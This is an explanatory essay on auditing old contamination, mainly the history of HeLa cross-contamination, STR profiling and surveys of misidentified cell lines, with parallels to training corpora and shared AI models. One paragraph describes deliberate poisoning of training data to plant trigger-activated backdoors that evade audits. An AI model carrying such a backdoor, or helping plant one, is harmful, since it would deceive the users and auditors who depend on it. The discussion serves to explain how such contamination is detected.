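# Finding Old Contamination in Shared Biological References and in Trained AI Models

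## What contamination is and why it can stay hidden

Contamination is material in a shared resource that does not belong there or is mislabeled. Examples include a vial of "throat cancer" cells that holds cervical cancer cells, an animal genome with stretches of bacterial DNA in it, and a collection of web text that includes the answers to a test later used to grade a model. Biologists learned, often decades later, that many of the cells and genome records they relied on were contaminated. Developers and users of AI models now similarly rely on text collections and models that they did not make and cannot easily inspect. Whether they can still find old contamination in them depends on what evidence it leaves behind, which biologists have spent more than fifty years working out for their own materials.

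### The shared objects

A cell line begins as a piece of tissue, often from a tumour, whose cells someone gets to grow in a dish. Most human cells eventually stop dividing, but those of a continuous line keep going, so a single sample can supply laboratories around the world for decades. A laboratory keeps the line alive by passaging it, which means moving some of the cells to fresh medium when they fill the dish, and it freezes vials as a reserve. *UKCCCR Guidelines for the Use of Cell Lines in Cancer Research*, a British code of practice from 2000, advised going back to the frozen reserve every ten passages or every three months, whichever came sooner. Early practice was looser. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (Weiskirchen, 2026) describes stocks travelling between laboratories in thermos flasks and newspaper, with no standard names and no quarantine.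 If even a few stray cells from another culture get in and grow faster than the original cells, they replace them in a flask that still carries the original label.

A genome assembly is a reconstruction of an organism's DNA. Sequencing machines read the DNA in short pieces, and software joins overlapping pieces into longer stretches called contigs. Researchers deposit the assembly in GenBank, the public archive of DNA sequences, and the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) selects the better assemblies for a curated collection, RefSeq. Other biologists identify new sequences by comparing them with these references. Foreign DNA can enter at almost any stage. *Terminating contamination* (Steinegger and Salzberg, 2020) lists reagents, laboratory materials and other samples on the same sequencing run as sources. An organism's parasites and gut microbes can also be collected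 along with its tissue. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2024) reports maize DNA from cornstarch used as an absorbent when shipping samples.

A training corpus is the text, images or other data from which an AI model learns. Most large text corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive that *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) puts at more than 250 billion web pages over 18 years. Corpus makers then filter this material. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly released language model, describes a process that began with 252.6 billion documents. Automatic rules against spam, repetition and similar problems cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Nobody can read that many documents, so whatever the rules miss stays in. The Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle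 Royale over Generative AI* examined 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on Common Crawl data.

A foundation model is a model trained on a broad corpus that people can adapt to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. The model is a file of weights, often billions of numbers. Other developers download the file and fine-tune it (train it further on narrower data), compress it, or merge it with another model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants across five generations.

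### Presence, origin and effect

A retrospective audit checks a resource for contamination after people have begun to use it. It has to determine whether foreign material is present, where it came from, and whether it changed any results. Good evidence on one of these questions can be poor evidence on the others, as a small case from 2025 shows.

A Russian chemist noticed the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper. It had already got past reviewers and editors at several journals, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them had read across a column break and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. The team then gave several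 language models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not.

That settles presence fairly well, but the origin is less certain. Snoswell and colleagues compared what outsiders know of the models' training data and named Common Crawl as the most likely route. This is plausible, since Common Crawl supplied over 80% of GPT-3's training text, according to the Mozilla Foundation. But GPT-3 was also far larger than the two older models, and larger models memorise more, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. The models' effect on published papers is even harder to establish. The phrase appears in 22 papers, but two of them date from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. The likely cause in those two is a translation error, because the Farsi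 words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Any later paper could have got the phrase from a model or from the same translation error.

Snoswell and colleagues used two sorts of evidence. The models' completions are forensic evidence, which an investigator reads from the object itself. Knowledge of the training sets is provenance evidence, which comes from records of the object's origin and history. Each may fill gaps in the other. For example, the standard forensic test for human cells is the STR profile, a DNA fingerprint built from the lengths of short repeated sequences. It can tie a culture to one individual, but Ralston and Haskayne (2026) point out in *Cell line authentication* that it cannot show which tissue the cells came from unless a traceable record leads back to the original biopsy.

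Records have the opposite weakness, because the people who wrote them may have made mistakes. Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025), in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, note that biological databases depend on submitters to state where their data came from, and that nobody can readily verify these statements. For AI models, the records are often missing. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues mapped had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises two other surveys of Hugging Face. In one, 96% of 1.82 million models had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong. In the other, training datasets were disclosed for only 14% of 159,000 models.

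Pop and colleagues think that database errors have probably done limited damage to computational biology overall, because the errors cancel out, are outweighed by good data, or are caught in follow-up experiments. They add that few people have tried to measure the damage systematically. Their view is a fair reason not to treat every contaminated record as a false finding, but it doesn't establish how many false findings there are.

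Contamination may also be deliberate. Poisoning means placing data in a corpus to change how a model trained on it behaves. The result may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The same three questions apply, but they are harder for an auditor to answer. Maize DNA escaped a screening program by accident, whereas a poisoner can choose material that looks ordinary, and a model with a backdoor can give normal answers to every question that lacks the trigger. There is a precedent in the malicious code that attackers hide inside model files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites work in which such code evaded existing scanners. Forensic evidence will seldom show intent, because the same false sentence on a web page could have been planted or written carelessly, and only the page's history would show which.

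### Why faults last

According to *Chromosomal instability and its effect on cell lines*, laboratories commonly take cell lines from colleagues without verifying them and assume that the cells still have their original properties. The *International Journal of Cancer* has required proof of identity for human cell lines since 2010. *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 65% of the 747 relevant manuscripts the journal considered between 2018 and 2021 still arrived without valid documents. The cells in those manuscripts may have been the right ones, but the researchers had done the experiments and written them up before providing valid proof of what the cells were.

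Model users behave similarly. Nguyen and colleagues searched open-source software for references to 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. They found references to 22.1% of the models, and developers had fine-tuned 419 further models from flagged ones. None of the recurring code patterns the researchers found around these models verified where a model had come from. The flags concerned dangerous code and tampered model structure, so the study doesn't cover tainted training data. It is still strong evidence of users' habits, because the warnings were already public.

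People may have the means to detect contamination long before they use them. Kryukov and Imanishi (2016), in *Human Contamination in Public Genome Assemblies*, examined 45,735 assemblies and found human DNA in 154 that should have had none. Most of the contaminating sequence had been in the human reference genome for over a decade, so an ordinary comparison could have detected it.

By the time someone tests for contamination, the copies can no longer be recalled. WISH is a line of HeLa cervical cancer cells that biologists long took for cells of the amnion, the membrane around a fetus. Reputable suppliers now say clearly that it is HeLa, but Ralston and Haskayne still find studies that use WISH to investigate the amnion. Withdrawing a dataset does not help much either. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined image datasets that had drawn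 ethical criticism, including some that their makers had retracted. According to a post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, 135 papers used DukeMTMC, one of the retracted datasets, or datasets derived from it. At least 116 of them used the derived datasets. GenBank entries are also hard to correct because GenBank is an archive and can change or remove an entry only with the submitter's permission.

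Resources derived from a contaminated one then carry the same fault under a different name. Steinegger and Salzberg predicted that 14,148 entries in NR, NCBI's large protein database, were contaminants, and 7,359 of those also appeared in UniProt, a separate protein database. Less is known about how faults spread between models. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a flaw in one foundation model might cause the same failure in everything adapted from it, but they called for more research on how far this happens, since developers can also train a behaviour out during adaptation.

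A test for contamination can itself rely on a contaminated reference. Astashyn and colleagues describe an earlier search program that flagged 22,013 sequences in a mouse genome as foreign because they matched entries for other species. These matches resulted from faults in the reference, such as a plant sequence that contained mouse DNA.

### What a flag is worth

False alarms like these are a reason to check how often any test errs and in which direction. Sensitivity is the share of contaminated items that the test flags, and specificity is the share of clean items that it does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags, or 100% minus the specificity.

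Measuring these figures requires items whose true status is known. To test NCBI's screening program FCS-GX, Astashyn and colleagues cut apparently clean genomes into fragments and screened them twice. In the first run they entered a false host, for instance labeling a bacterium's DNA as human, so the program ought to flag every fragment. In the second they entered the true species, so it ought to flag none. The second run is a negative control, which shows what a clean result looks like. Specificity was above 99.98%, and sensitivity was above 95% for many species.

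As an illustration with numbers of that size, suppose a database holds a million sequences and 1.3% of them, or 13,000, are contaminated. (FCS-GX flagged 1.30% of the sequences it screened in GenBank, but the true share may differ.) A test with 95% sensitivity correctly flags 12,350 of the 13,000. With 99.98% specificity, it also wrongly flags 0.02% of the 987,000 clean sequences, or about 197, so about 98% of all its flags are correct.

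Now keep the sensitivity and let the false positive rate rise to 5%, a conventional threshold in statistics. The test still makes 12,350 true flags, but it adds 49,350 false ones, and only one flag in five is right. In general, if *p* is the share of items with contamination, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This share shrinks as contamination becomes rarer. The last two rows below repeat the calculation for a database in which only one sequence in a thousand is contaminated.

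| Share contaminated | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 0.02% | 12,350 | 197 | 98% |
| 1.3% | 5% | 12,350 | 49,350 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 950 | 200 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |

Missed contamination also matters, and it is harder to notice. The 95% applies when the program's reference collection includes the contaminating species. When Astashyn and colleagues excluded that species from the comparison, median sensitivity for fragments of a thousand bases fell to 81–89% for bacteria and similar organisms, and to 17–63% for animals, plants, fungi and other complex organisms. At 40% sensitivity, the test in the example would miss 7,800 of the 13,000 contaminated sequences, and its output would not show that it had missed them.

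### Separate entries and shared weights

A database stores its entries separately, while training blends its data into shared weights. An auditor who finds bacterial DNA in GenBank can identify the record that contains it, and if the submitter agrees to remove it, the other records don't change. Someone with access to a training corpus can likewise search its documents and delete from them.

A model has no such list. During training, each batch of text shifts the weights a little, and later batches shift the same weights again, so an auditor cannot open the file and find where a given web page went. Traces do survive, as GPT-3's nonsense phrase shows, but as tendencies in what the model produces. Pop and colleagues describe working out how much one data point influenced a system's output as a complex problem that researchers have yet to settle. Cleaning the corpus does not change models already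 trained on it, so a model that has learned the phrase would go on producing it even if someone deleted every copy from Common Crawl.

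## Identity tests that exposed HeLa and other wrong cell lines

George Gey of Johns Hopkins established the HeLa cell line in 1951 from the cervical tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a 31-year-old African American woman. It was the first human line to grow indefinitely, and Gey sent it to anyone who asked. Other laboratories tried to grow lines from their own patients' tissue, often close to their HeLa cultures. Most of these new cultures eventually died, but some seemed to become permanent. By the mid-1960s biologists had a stock of established human lines with names like Chang liver and Intestine 407, each supposedly from a different donor.

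Biologists could already detect cells of the wrong species in a culture by examining chromosomes or using antibodies. Those methods were of little use when both sets of cells were human, as the geneticist Stanley Gartler noted in *Apparent HeLa Cell Contamination of Human Heteroploid Cell Lines* (1968). He needed an inherited trait that differs between people and stays the same when their cells are grown in culture.

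### Gartler's enzyme test

Gartler used glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase (G6PD), an enzyme with several inherited forms. Type A moves through a gel faster than type B under an electric current, so a stained gel shows which form a culture makes. He also tested a second enzyme, phosphoglucomutase (PGM). O'Brien (2001), in *Cell culture forensics*, recounts that Gartler told a conference in Bedford, Pennsylvania, in 1966 that the first 18 established human lines he had tested were all type A. He then tested more lines, which is probably why later accounts disagree about the number. The 1968 paper reports 20 lines, all with the same types of both enzymes.

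Most of the lines were labeled as coming from white donors. Type A occurs almost only in people of African descent, and in only about 30% of them, so most of the lines should have been type B. HeLa was one of the original 18 lines, which leaves 17 others. Even if the labels were wrong and every donor was Black, the chance that 17 unrelated donors would all have type A is 0.3^17, or about one in 770 million.

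The result therefore could not be a coincidence. HeLa was the most likely contaminant because it was type A, laboratories everywhere grew it, and it outgrew most other human cells. Gartler concluded that HeLa had got into the other cultures and replaced the original cells.

The argument worked because Lacks had a variant rare among the supposed donors. If HeLa had been type B, Gartler would have found type B in the lines from white donors, as expected, and the contamination would have stayed hidden. Lab Manager's *Cell Line Characterization Methods Reviewed* makes the same point about single-enzyme tests. For the same reason, the G6PD test could not reveal contamination of one type B line by another.

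Some biologists preferred another explanation, that cells might switch from type B to type A as they adapt to permanent life in a dish. In *Isoenzyme Characterization of Animal Cell Cultures*, Montes de Oca, Macy and Shannon (1969) checked 34 human lines held by the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a large repository, and found 24 of type A and 10 of type B. All the type A lines had abnormal chromosome numbers and seemed able to grow forever, while almost all the type B lines had normal or near-normal chromosomes and apparently limited lifespans.

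HeLa contamination would produce this pattern, but the switching theory also predicts it. Two other results from the same study count against switching. A type B line called RPMI 2650 was still growing after more than 100 passages and had not changed type. Permanent lines from mice and hamsters made the same form of G6PD as fresh tissue from those animals. Gartler had also looked for a switch in more than 100 human tumours and had not found one.

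### How an intruder takes over

It takes very little contamination for one cell line to replace another. According to WSU News, Gartler told an audience at Washington State University in his late eighties that a single HeLa cell landing in a dish was enough. Cells can travel in airborne droplets, in pipettes or in a shared bottle of growth medium. In *Cross-contamination of human cell lines*, a 1988 letter about a later South African case, Thornley, Veale and colleagues blamed technicians who "seem to have an overwhelming urge" to feed two lines from one bottle.

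After that, the outcome depends mostly on growth rates. Suppose the intruder doubles every *a* days and the original cells double every *b* days. If *R*₀ is the starting ratio of intruders to original cells, the ratio after *t* days is

*R* = *R*₀ × 2^(*t*/*a* − *t*/*b*).

If contaminating cells double every day and the original cells double every two days (made-up but reasonable rates), the ratio of contaminating to original cells doubles every two days. A contaminant that starts as one cell in a million stays below 1% of the culture for almost four weeks, then exceeds 99% within another four. Moving cells to a fresh dish doesn't help much, because on average it carries over both kinds in proportion, although a lone contaminating cell may be thrown out with the surplus.

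A contaminating cell line can also take over a culture without growing faster than the original. Laboratories use an enzyme, trypsin, to loosen cells from the dish before moving them. If the contaminating cells come loose more easily, each transfer increases their share of the culture, as Bian, Yang and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Combination of Species Identification and STR Profiling Identifies Cross-contaminated Cells*.

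Workers look at their cultures under a microscope almost every day, but this is a weak safeguard against contamination. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid detection of low‐level HeLa cell contamination in cell culture*, deliberately added 1% HeLa to three stomach cancer lines and could not recognise the HeLa cells by eye. If the two kinds of cell look alike, the contaminant can completely replace the original cells without anyone noticing. Someone trying to start a new line could even mistake this for success, because a culture they expected to die would recover and keep growing.

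### Nelson-Rees and his lists

Walter Nelson-Rees, a chromosome specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, added a much more specific test. Chromosomes in cancer cells often break and rejoin abnormally, and the cells pass on these rearrangements when they divide. Treating the chromosomes with trypsin and Giemsa stain produces light and dark bands that show where each piece came from. HeLa has several distinctive rearranged chromosomes, called "markers". An unrelated line may well have type A G6PD, but it is very unlikely to have the same set of markers.

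*HeLa cultures defined* (1976), by Nelson-Rees and Flandermeyer, gave four criteria for identifying a culture as HeLa, whatever its label: type A G6PD, type 1 PGM at two gene loci, no Y chromosome, and the HeLa marker chromosomes. The marker chromosomes provide most of the evidence. The missing Y is weak evidence by itself, because half of all donors are women and lines from men often lose the Y in culture.

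The 1976 paper named eleven more contaminated lines. O'Brien reports that over about 15 years Nelson-Rees found HeLa in more than 40 cultures with other names and published several lists in *Science*. Weiskirchen mentions KB, HEp-2, Chang liver and Intestine 407 among the contaminated cultures. These four had been mistaken for cells of the mouth and throat, larynx, liver and intestine, respectively.

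Many biologists took this badly. A listed line reflected badly on the researcher whose name was attached to it, even if someone else had caused the mix-up. O'Brien, who had worked with Nelson-Rees, describes him as charismatic "if vitriolic" and says discussion soon stopped being civil. In 1981 *Nature* accused Nelson-Rees of vigilantism, and he retired abruptly around that time. Gartler told his Washington State audience that some scientists still hadn't forgiven him.

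Some of the opposition was based on evidence. *Absence of HeLa cell contamination in 169 cell lines* (1977) reported that 169 of 192 tumour lines were type B, and therefore not HeLa. Three of the other 23 came from Black donors, and the paper expressed doubt that all of the remaining 20 were HeLa. *Distinction of seventy-one cultured human tumor cell lines by polymorphic enzyme analysis* later described a type A line from a white donor that was not HeLa. Type A was therefore only grounds for suspicion, although type B could rule out HeLa. But Nelson-Rees's criteria already required more than type A, and these surveys do not clear the lines that met all four criteria.

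The weakness of chromosome analysis was that it relied on expert judgement. Thornley and colleagues worked with the Hcu lines, which supposedly came from the oesophageal tumours of different South African patients. Someone in their laboratory suspected from the chromosomes that two of the lines had a common ancestor, but two outside laboratories gave conflicting opinions. DNA fingerprinting then showed that all but one of the surviving Hcu lines were the same cells, which were not HeLa. Biologists needed a test that could compare any two lines and give the same result whoever read it.

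### From enzymes to DNA profiles

O'Brien's group tried to build a genetic signature for cell lines from seven enzymes. *Enzyme polymorphisms as genetic signatures in human cell cultures* (1977) reports that the group could tell apart all but one of the 351 pairs among 27 common human lines.

The method relies on the product rule. If one person in ten has a certain form of one enzyme, one in five has a certain form of another, and people inherit the two independently, then one in fifty has both. Each additional enzyme makes the combination rarer. For the lines O'Brien's group tested, the average frequency of the full combination was 0.004, or one in 250.

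That is good enough for comparing one culture with one suspect, but in a collection the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of lines. There are 210 pairs among 21 lines, and O'Brien puts the chance of at least one accidental match at 50%.

Short tandem repeats (STRs) largely solved this problem. An STR is a place in the genome, or locus, where a sequence of two to six DNA letters repeats several times in a row. The number of repeats varies a lot between people but usually stays the same as cells divide. A laboratory copies the chosen loci, labels the copies with fluorescent dyes and sorts them by length. Each length at a locus is an allele, and a person has one or two alleles per locus, depending on whether both parents passed on the same length. For example, HeLa has alleles of 11 and 12 repeats at the locus D5S818, but only one allele, of 7 repeats, at TH01.

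The 2011 edition of the standard for human cell lines, which ATCC developed under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), used eight loci: CSF1PO, D5S818, D7S820, D13S317, D16S539, TH01, TPOX and vWA. The 2022 edition added D3S1358, D8S1179, D18S51, D21S11 and FGA. Weiskirchen gives the probability that two unrelated people match at every locus:

| Loci | African American population | White population |
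|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 13 | 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.97 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

These tiny probabilities come from multiplying the match probabilities at each locus. For white people, eight loci with a match probability of about one in ten each give 10⁻⁸. The five newer loci vary more, with a match probability of about one in twenty each, and including them gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The multiplication is valid only if a person's alleles at each locus are independent of those at the others, so test designers choose loci on different chromosomes or far apart on the same one. The figures also don't apply to close relatives, who share many alleles.

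In 2001 ATCC held over 2,000 human cell lines, which make about two million possible pairs. About 8,000 of those pairs would match by chance on the seven enzymes. With eight STR loci, the expected number of chance matches is about 0.02, and with thirteen it is practically zero.

### Scoring a match

Those probabilities are for perfect matches, but two cultures of the same line often differ slightly after years apart. Requiring a perfect match would reject many genuine matches, so analysts calculate the share of alleles that two profiles have in common.

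The 2001 study O'Brien was commenting on, by John Masters and colleagues, looked for a threshold by comparing lines known to be mixed up with lines that were not. Unrelated lines shared 20% of their alleles on average and never more than 60%. In 99% of 264 pairings among the known mix-ups, the two lines shared over 70%. Masters's group proposed a threshold of 80%, which kept false matches very rare but could miss a few real ones.

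The 2022 standard requires at least 13 loci and defines a score of 80% or more as a match. A score from 60% to 79% is a partial match that needs further investigation, and anything lower is a mismatch.

There are several ways to calculate the percentage, and they can disagree. Andrews, Lloyd and colleagues (2024), in *STRprofiler*, a program for comparing profiles, give three formulas. The Tanabe score is twice the number of shared alleles divided by the total number of alleles in both profiles. The two Masters scores divide the shared alleles by the number in just one of the profiles, either the tested sample's or the reference's. Suppose a sample has 15 alleles, its reference has 17, and they share 13:

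| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tanabe | 2 × 13 / (15 + 17) | 81% |
| Masters, against the sample | 13 / 15 | 87% |
| Masters, against the reference | 13 / 17 | 76% |

With a threshold of 80%, the same pair passes on two scores and fails on the third. According to Weiskirchen, some users apply a stricter 90% threshold to the Tanabe score, which the pair would also fail. A report of an "81% match" is hard to interpret unless it includes the formula. In practice, the choice of formula seldom matters because most pairs score far from the threshold. Andrews and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Tanabe and Masters formulas with an 80% threshold gave the right answer in 98–99% of cases.

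### Six lines from salivary gland tumours

Researchers studied adenoid cystic carcinoma, a cancer of the salivary glands, with cell lines that they passed between laboratories without depositing them in a repository. In *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification*, Phuchareon, Ohta and colleagues (2009) profiled six of these lines at eight loci plus a sex marker and found that all six were contaminated or misidentified.

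ACC2, ACC3 and ACCM were HeLa, with match scores of 94% to 100% against a fresh HeLa culture from ATCC. Another group had just reported the same result for those three. ACCS matched T24, a bladder cancer line. ACCNS and CAC2 gave no signal at any human locus, so Phuchareon and colleagues tested a mitochondrial gene that differs between species. The test identified ACCNS as mouse cells and CAC2 as rat cells.

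The ACCS result shows what drift looks like. ECV304, which its makers had introduced as a line from the lining of blood vessels, is also T24 under another name. The three profiles differ at only three loci:

| Locus | T24 | ECV304 | ACCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSF1PO | 10, 12 | 12 | 12 |
| D5S818 | 10, 12 | 10 | 10 |
| TPOX | 8, 11 | 8, 11 | 8 |

ACCS has lost three of T24's 13 alleles, counting the sex marker, and has none that T24 lacks. ECV304 has also lost two of those three. The Tanabe score for ACCS and T24 is 20/23, or 87%, but dividing the shared alleles by T24's total gives 77%, which is below the threshold even though the lost alleles explain the whole difference. A person comparing the two profiles would see this at once, so the profiles are worth keeping along with the scores.

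Phuchareon and colleagues also considered whether their own laboratory had contaminated the lines. They had never grown these lines at the same time as HeLa, and they had no T24, mouse or rat cells in their incubators. Two batches of ACC2 from unrelated laboratories were both HeLa, so HeLa almost certainly replaced ACC2 before the batches were separated. The researchers had only one batch of each of the other lines, so there is weaker evidence about when those were replaced.

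### Blind spots

Some lines drift too much for the usual threshold. Certain tumours repair DNA copying errors badly, so their repeats keep changing length, which is called microsatellite instability. Andrews and colleagues say that most of the 1–2% of wrong answers come from such lines. Testing more loci or another kind of genetic marker may settle these cases. Lines can also lose the Y chromosome, as about 45% of lines from men have, according to Weiskirchen. ACC3 supposedly came from a 49-year-old man, so its missing Y alone would have been weak evidence that the line was misidentified.

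The test can miss a contaminant that makes up less than about 10% of the cells. When Lin and colleagues profiled cultures containing 1% HeLa, the profiles showed no sign of it. At the growth rates in the earlier example, a contaminant at 1% would pass 10% about a week later, so a clean result can quickly go out of date. Lin and colleagues developed a more sensitive test that looks for DNA from HPV-18, a papillomavirus, which HeLa carries. This test detected HeLa at 1%, but it would miss any contaminant without that virus.

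Larger mixtures produce extra alleles, since cells from one donor should have no more than two at a locus. Three alleles at a single locus may just be the result of drift. For example, one of the two ACC2 batches had 16, 17 and 18 repeats at vWA, where HeLa has 16 and 18. STRprofiler therefore flags a culture only if three or more loci have at least three alleles.

The standard test for human cell lines, STR profiling, does not detect animal cells. Bian and colleagues, who work at a national cell bank in Beijing, tested 482 human tumour lines for both species and STR profile. Of the 386 with correct profiles, three also contained cells of another species. Two of these, the placental cancer line BeWo and the lung cancer line PG-LH7, contained mouse cells. The BeWo culture had two visibly different kinds of cell, which was a warning, but PG-LH7 gave no such warning. Many of the cell bank's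 customers order only the STR test because they consider it the gold standard, and they would have received a clean report for both cultures.

The last problem is that a profile can confirm a line's identity only if there is something to compare it with. Bian and colleagues counted as authentic 43 lines with no published profile. For 18 of these, the line's profile matched that of the donor's original tissue, which the centre had kept. Another 17 had profiles unlike any in the main database, and 8 matched the line they descended from. The researchers called these 25 only provisionally correct. That seems right, because a unique profile shows that a line is not one of the known contaminants, but it could still be an unrecorded line or cells from the wrong patient.

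A cell line can fail an identity test even when there is no reference to compare it with. Five lung cancer lines from one depositor supposedly came from five patients but had only two profiles among them, so at least three of the labels had to be wrong, though the test could not show which.

Even a published reference may come from the wrong cells. Bian and colleagues cite evidence that U87MG, a widely used brain tumour line, differs from the cells originally established under that name. The current line probably came from a brain tumour, but nobody knows which patient's. A culture can therefore match the distributed U87MG stock perfectly and still not come from the recorded patient.

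### What a match leaves open

A match is strong evidence that two cultures came from the same person, but it cannot show which label is wrong. For example, researchers long used MDA-MB-435 as a breast cancer line, and Weiskirchen counts more than 1,200 publications based on it between 1982 and 2016. Its DNA is indistinguishable from that of M14, a melanoma line. From the profiles alone, M14 could just as well be a mislabeled breast cancer line. Phuchareon and colleagues and Weiskirchen both treat MDA-MB-435 as the mislabeled line, but that judgement requires evidence about the cells' tissue or history as well as the match.

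For the salivary gland lines, dates alone showed that HeLa had contaminated ACC2 and T24 had contaminated ACCS, rather than the reverse. Gey established HeLa 35 years before anyone reported ACC2, and T24 dates from 1970, while ACCS dates from 1990.

A correct profile also does not guarantee that the cells still behave as they used to. Weiskirchen gives the example of heavily gene-edited stem cells, which may have large chromosomal rearrangements and still match their parent line at every locus.

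The date of contamination is the hardest thing to establish, because a profile identifies the cells in the tube today, while the experiments in question may be ten years old. When Thornley and colleagues asked whether researchers should retract work on contaminated lines, the editor of the *British Journal of Cancer* replied that it would often be difficult to establish when the contamination had occurred. For the Hcu lines, an old frozen culture already contained the contaminating cells, so the contamination had occurred by 1979. Thornley and colleagues advised laboratories to store cells from the first and second cultures of every line, so that researchers could later trace the line to its source.

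## Surveys of misidentified cells and the papers that used them

Estimating how many cell cultures are misidentified requires testing hundreds of them, and the result depends on where they come from. The large surveys all tested whatever cultures laboratories sent in, rather than a random sample of those in use.

In *False and mycoplasma-contaminated leukemia-lymphoma cell lines*, Drexler, Dirks and colleagues (2017) reviewed 848 lines that 290 laboratories had sent to DSMZ, a German cell bank. A culture collection in Wuhan produced two surveys, *Genetic profiling reveals an alarming rate of cross-contamination among human cell lines* (2015) and *Investigation of Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 278 Widely Used Tumor Cell Lines* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2017). Souren and colleagues counted the false lines in manuscripts that the *International Journal of Cancer* considered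 under its proof-of-identity rule. Ralston and Haskayne reported results from NorthGene, a British company that sells identity tests and so gains business when laboratories worry about contamination.

| Survey | Cells covered | Misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler and colleagues | Lines from their originators or from cell banks, 1990–2014 | Fell from 15% to 6% |
| Drexler and colleagues | Lines from other laboratories, 1990–2014 | 14–18% throughout |
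| *Genetic profiling reveals an alarming rate of cross-contamination among human cell lines* | 380 samples from 113 Chinese sources, 2009–2013 | 25% |
| Huang and colleagues | 278 samples from 28 Chinese institutes, 2014–2016 | 46% |
| Souren and colleagues | 4,138 lines in 747 manuscripts, 2018–2021 | 5.2% |
| Ralston and Haskayne | 1,328 lines from paying customers, 2024–2025 | 4.7%, then 2.4% |

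### Why the rates differ

The German figures show how much the supplier matters. About one in six lines obtained second-hand from another laboratory was false, and that share did not fall in 25 years. The share of second-hand lines infected with mycoplasma, a bacterium that lives in cell cultures, did fall, from 48% to 21%, so laboratories had evidently become more careful about infection but not about identity.

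In China, misidentification depended most on where a line had been established. In the earlier Wuhan survey, 59 of the 69 samples of lines established in China were misidentified, and nearly all of these were HeLa or an apparent HeLa hybrid. Of the other 311 samples, 12% were misidentified. These figures are for samples rather than distinct lines, so one old mistake can be counted several times. According to Souren and colleagues, the 59 samples represented only 30 different lines.

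The second Wuhan survey included a larger share of lines established in China, but this explains little of the jump from 25% to 46%. With the earlier survey's mix, the later rate would still have been about 40%, because the rate for lines from outside China had also risen sharply, to 33%. A change in who sent the samples may explain more of the jump. The second survey had only 28 senders, and 22 of them sent at least one bad sample. In 2019 the same collection recorded a rate of 24.1%. Souren and colleagues attribute most of this drop to a growing number of samples from companies, since the rate for hospital samples was still about 45%.

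The journal's 5.2% is low partly because its authors knew they would have to prove what their cells were, which presumably put off some who could not. It is also a minimum, because authors never produced valid documents for 1,047 of the 4,138 lines, and the editors could detect a problem in those only if the line was already known to be false. About 90 of the 216 misidentified lines were not on record as false and could be detected only by testing. If such lines were equally common among the undocumented 1,047, there would be about 30 more, and the overall rate would be 5.9%. The rate also varied a lot by tissue, reaching 25.4% for stomach cancer lines.

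NorthGene's figures are the lowest in the table despite its commercial interest. Ralston and Haskayne say the figures could be biased in either direction. Customers who test routinely are probably more careful than average, but some may send a line because they already suspect it. The fall from 2024 to 2025 could simply reflect a change in customers. None of the misidentified lines was on the international register of known false lines, so the mistakes probably happened recently, in the customers' own laboratories.

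### Counting the papers

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, tried to count the papers that used misidentified cell lines. They started with 451 lines that the register listed in December 2016 as having no known authentic stock. Many papers name their cell lines only in the methods section, which ordinary literature indexes do not cover, so they had to search indirectly.

Their first method was to find the paper that announced each line and collect every paper that cited it. They found announcements for 255 lines. Their second was to search titles, abstracts and keywords for the name of any of the 451 lines together with the word "cell" or "cell line". They limited this search to the 25 research fields most common in the first method's results. Names such as WISH and CaVe brought up unrelated papers, so they tightened 26 search terms and dropped another 15.

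By August 2017 the two searches had found 32,755 papers. Both researchers read random samples of 100 papers and found that 6.5% were false positives, including some that used a listed line but reported its true origin. They put the false-positive rate at 10% at most, which would leave about 29,500 papers. They warned that the list can be used to measure the problem but not to show that any particular paper is contaminated.

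The searches probably missed more papers than they wrongly included. Souren and colleagues say cell line names, in their experience, rarely appear in the searchable parts of a paper. They cite a separate estimate of 9,894 papers for just two of the HeLa-contaminated lines, HEp-2 and Intestine 407. That estimate put the total cost of the research at about $990 million, or $100,000 a paper, but did not show how much of that was wasted.

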